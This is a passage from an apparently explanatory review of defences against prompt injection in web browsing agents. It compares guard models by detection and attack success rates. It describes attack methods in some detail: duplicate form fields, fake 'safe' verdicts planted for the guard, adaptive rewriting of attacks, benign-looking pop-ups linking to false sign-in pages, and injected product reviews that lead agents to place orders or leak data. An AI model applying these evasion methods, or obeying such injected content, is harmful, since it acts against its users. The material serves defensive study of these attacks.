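| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.6% | 85.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99.7% | 95.4% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 99.5% | 87.9% | 6.8% |
| BrowseSafe (text only) | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptArmor (text only) | 99.0% | 87.9% | 7.5% | 44.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8B | 84.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 1.3% |
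| WARD, 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |

BrowseSafe detected nearly all the attacks in the HTML but none of the pop-ups in screenshots. PromptArmor seems to have done better on pop-ups, but it also raised false alarms on about 88% of the harmless pages in that test. A text-only filter could not distinguish pages with pop-up attacks from harmless ones.

General models from 2026 detected nearly all the EIA samples, while some dedicated filters detected almost none. Cao and colleagues class Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard as general safety or jailbreak filters, so their scores partly reflect a different purpose. The general models' results do not show that agents built on them would resist EIA, because a model that is good at checking a page for injections may still choose the wrong field when filling in the page's form.

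The EIA test is also easier than it looks. It contains no harmless pages, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Cao and colleagues describe all 1,414 samples as form injections, and 177 original steps multiplied by eight positions gives 1,416, so the test probably leaves out mirror injection, in which the false field is a near copy of the real one. WARD also reads a simplified version of the HTML that keeps the text and tag names. If that version drops accessibility labels, the guard would never receive an instruction hidden in one.

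A duplicate field with no instruction would be even harder for a guard model to detect, because a guard trained to find manipulative text would find none. An attacker could leave the instruction out if it contributed as little as Yang and colleagues' results with GPT-4o suggest. Nobody appears to have tested this against WARD.

### False alarms and attacks on the guard

People may switch off a guard that raises too many false alarms. In 7,605 steps of ordinary browsing tasks on WebArena, another set of test websites, the larger version of WARD raised false alarms in 0.25% of steps, compared with 13.1% for the larger version of WebAgentGuard. WARD lowered the task completion rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

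Even a false-alarm rate of 0.25% could be a nuisance if real attacks are rare. Suppose that one page in 10,000 contains an injection and WARD detects every one. Over 10,000 pages, it would raise one correct alarm and about 25 false ones. If the agent stopped each time, users might get frustrated and learn to dismiss the alarms, including the real one.

An attacker can also target the guard, since it reads the same page as the agent. The simplest way is to put a fake "safe" verdict in the page. Cao and colleagues found that this badly affected guards that had not been trained against it. When they added fake verdicts to the HTML of the EIA samples, an early version of WARD's larger model detected only 40% of the samples. After they trained the model on 10,500 malicious samples with attacks on the guard and an equal number of harmless samples, detection rose to 100%, even though the test used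 a verdict format that was not in the training data.

In the last stage of training, an attacker revises its text after each failure, using the guard's reasoning and a record of what worked before. A separate model rejects attempts too weak to mislead an agent. The guard then trains on the attacks that got past it. It earns full reward for a correct verdict and location, and half for a correct verdict alone. For the larger model, this stage reduced the attacker's success rate from 21.9% to 3.1% on unfamiliar sites, with up to ten attempts per sample.

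That test used the same attack method and attacker model as the training, so Cao and colleagues also tried a different adaptive attacker, based on GPT-5.1, on 1,700 text tasks such as summarising and answering questions. This attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time against WARD's larger version and 92.2% of the time against PromptArmor. This is good evidence that WARD detects many kinds of injected instruction, though none of the tasks involved a web page.

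In one of WARD's failures, a user wanted a list of ten used bicycles in Berlin, and the attacker added a box with ten invented listings. The box contained no suspicious instructions, and many real websites offer similar summaries. Cao and colleagues accept that a stricter guard would also flag more honest pages.

The WARD paper says that WARD may miss pixel-level attacks such as WebInject, which it describes as less practical because the attacker needs control of the page. MIRAGE weakens that argument because its attacker needs only an advertising space and, in effect, a target agent built on a known open model.

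### A known attack is not a new one

A test on stored attacks measures the average success of those attacks. Security depends on the best attack that someone could find. If *s*(*a*, *D*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*, and *A*₀ is the stored set, then:

mean of *s*(*a*, *D*) over *A*₀ ≤ max of *s*(*a*, *D*) over all possible attacks

A defence can have a reported attack success rate near zero and still fail against most attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. The methods included automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed over 90% of the time in these tests.

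Two of these defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a benchmark of text-based agents, stored attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A typical successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's own task required. Repeating the user's request does not help much against such an attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. StruQ and a version of SecAlign were also among the 12 defences, and Hashmi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that adaptive attackers bypass both.

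*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) applied this kind of test to web agents. Its pop-ups look like routine security checks, sign-in notices or permission requests, but the button might lead to a malicious download or a false sign-in page. The link's address appears only in the HTML. In the adaptive version, a language model rewrites the pop-up and changes its background after feedback from the defence, with at most ten attempts.

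The table shows results for an agent that receives a screenshot and a list of page elements. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into the fake sign-in form or granted the permission. The first column uses pop-ups from VPI-Bench. Its success rate is low even without a defence because many of these pop-ups required several further steps.

| Defence | Openly malicious pop-ups | Routine-looking pop-ups | Routine-looking pop-ups, adapted |
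|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| Warning in the prompt (from WASP) | 38.0% | 93.7% | 97.4% |
| Worked examples in the prompt (Yang and colleagues) | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD, 2B | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

WARD stopped every openly malicious pop-up but almost none of the routine-looking ones, even before the attacker adapted. Its earlier success against adaptive attackers did not extend to these pop-ups, probably because the earlier attacks still had to contain manipulative text. The visible text in the routine-looking pop-ups could belong to a legitimate website. If WARD's simplified HTML omits link addresses, WARD also lacked the one detail that made the page dangerous.

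SnapGuard, a detector that uses only screenshots, got a misleadingly good score. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity, which plain borders in the test screenshots happened to trigger. It lost most of its protection once the attacker could change the background. DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. It resisted adaptive attacks better, but raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on pages with no attack.

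Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the new guard also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for this agent, up from 1.1%, and 38.9% for an agent that used only screenshots. The guard had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious. The comparison also used the fixed attack pages, so it does not show that the retrained guard would resist an attacker who adapted to it. Limiting which sites the agent may contact, as in COBRA, would address the destination directly.

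These success rates also come from a main agent that used an open model with only 8 billion parameters, and typing any text into the false sign-in form counted as a success, even if it was not a real password. The attack pages also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, but the team had selected pages that already worked on the first model. *MUZZLE* describes another automated system for finding such attacks, which looks for the most vulnerable parts of a page as an agent works and then writes attacks for them.

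### Injection rates with larger commercial models

Larger commercial models are also vulnerable when an agent uses them without a separate defence. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker could write product reviews, give ratings and edit seller information on a working copy of a shopping site, but could not change the site's code. Indirect injections succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

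These results come from independent tests of open-source agents, not of OpenAI's or Google's own browser products, which may have further safeguards. The rates also describe a selected set of attacks, because Wang and colleagues discarded many candidates during trial runs with other models for being unrealistic, too similar to others or hard to score. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a real action on the site, such as placing an order or disclosing personal data, and not if it only wrote about following the injection.

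Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs, and the agent usually still completed the user's task. Checking only whether the agent completed the task would therefore miss many of these attacks, as it would miss an email address typed into a hidden field.
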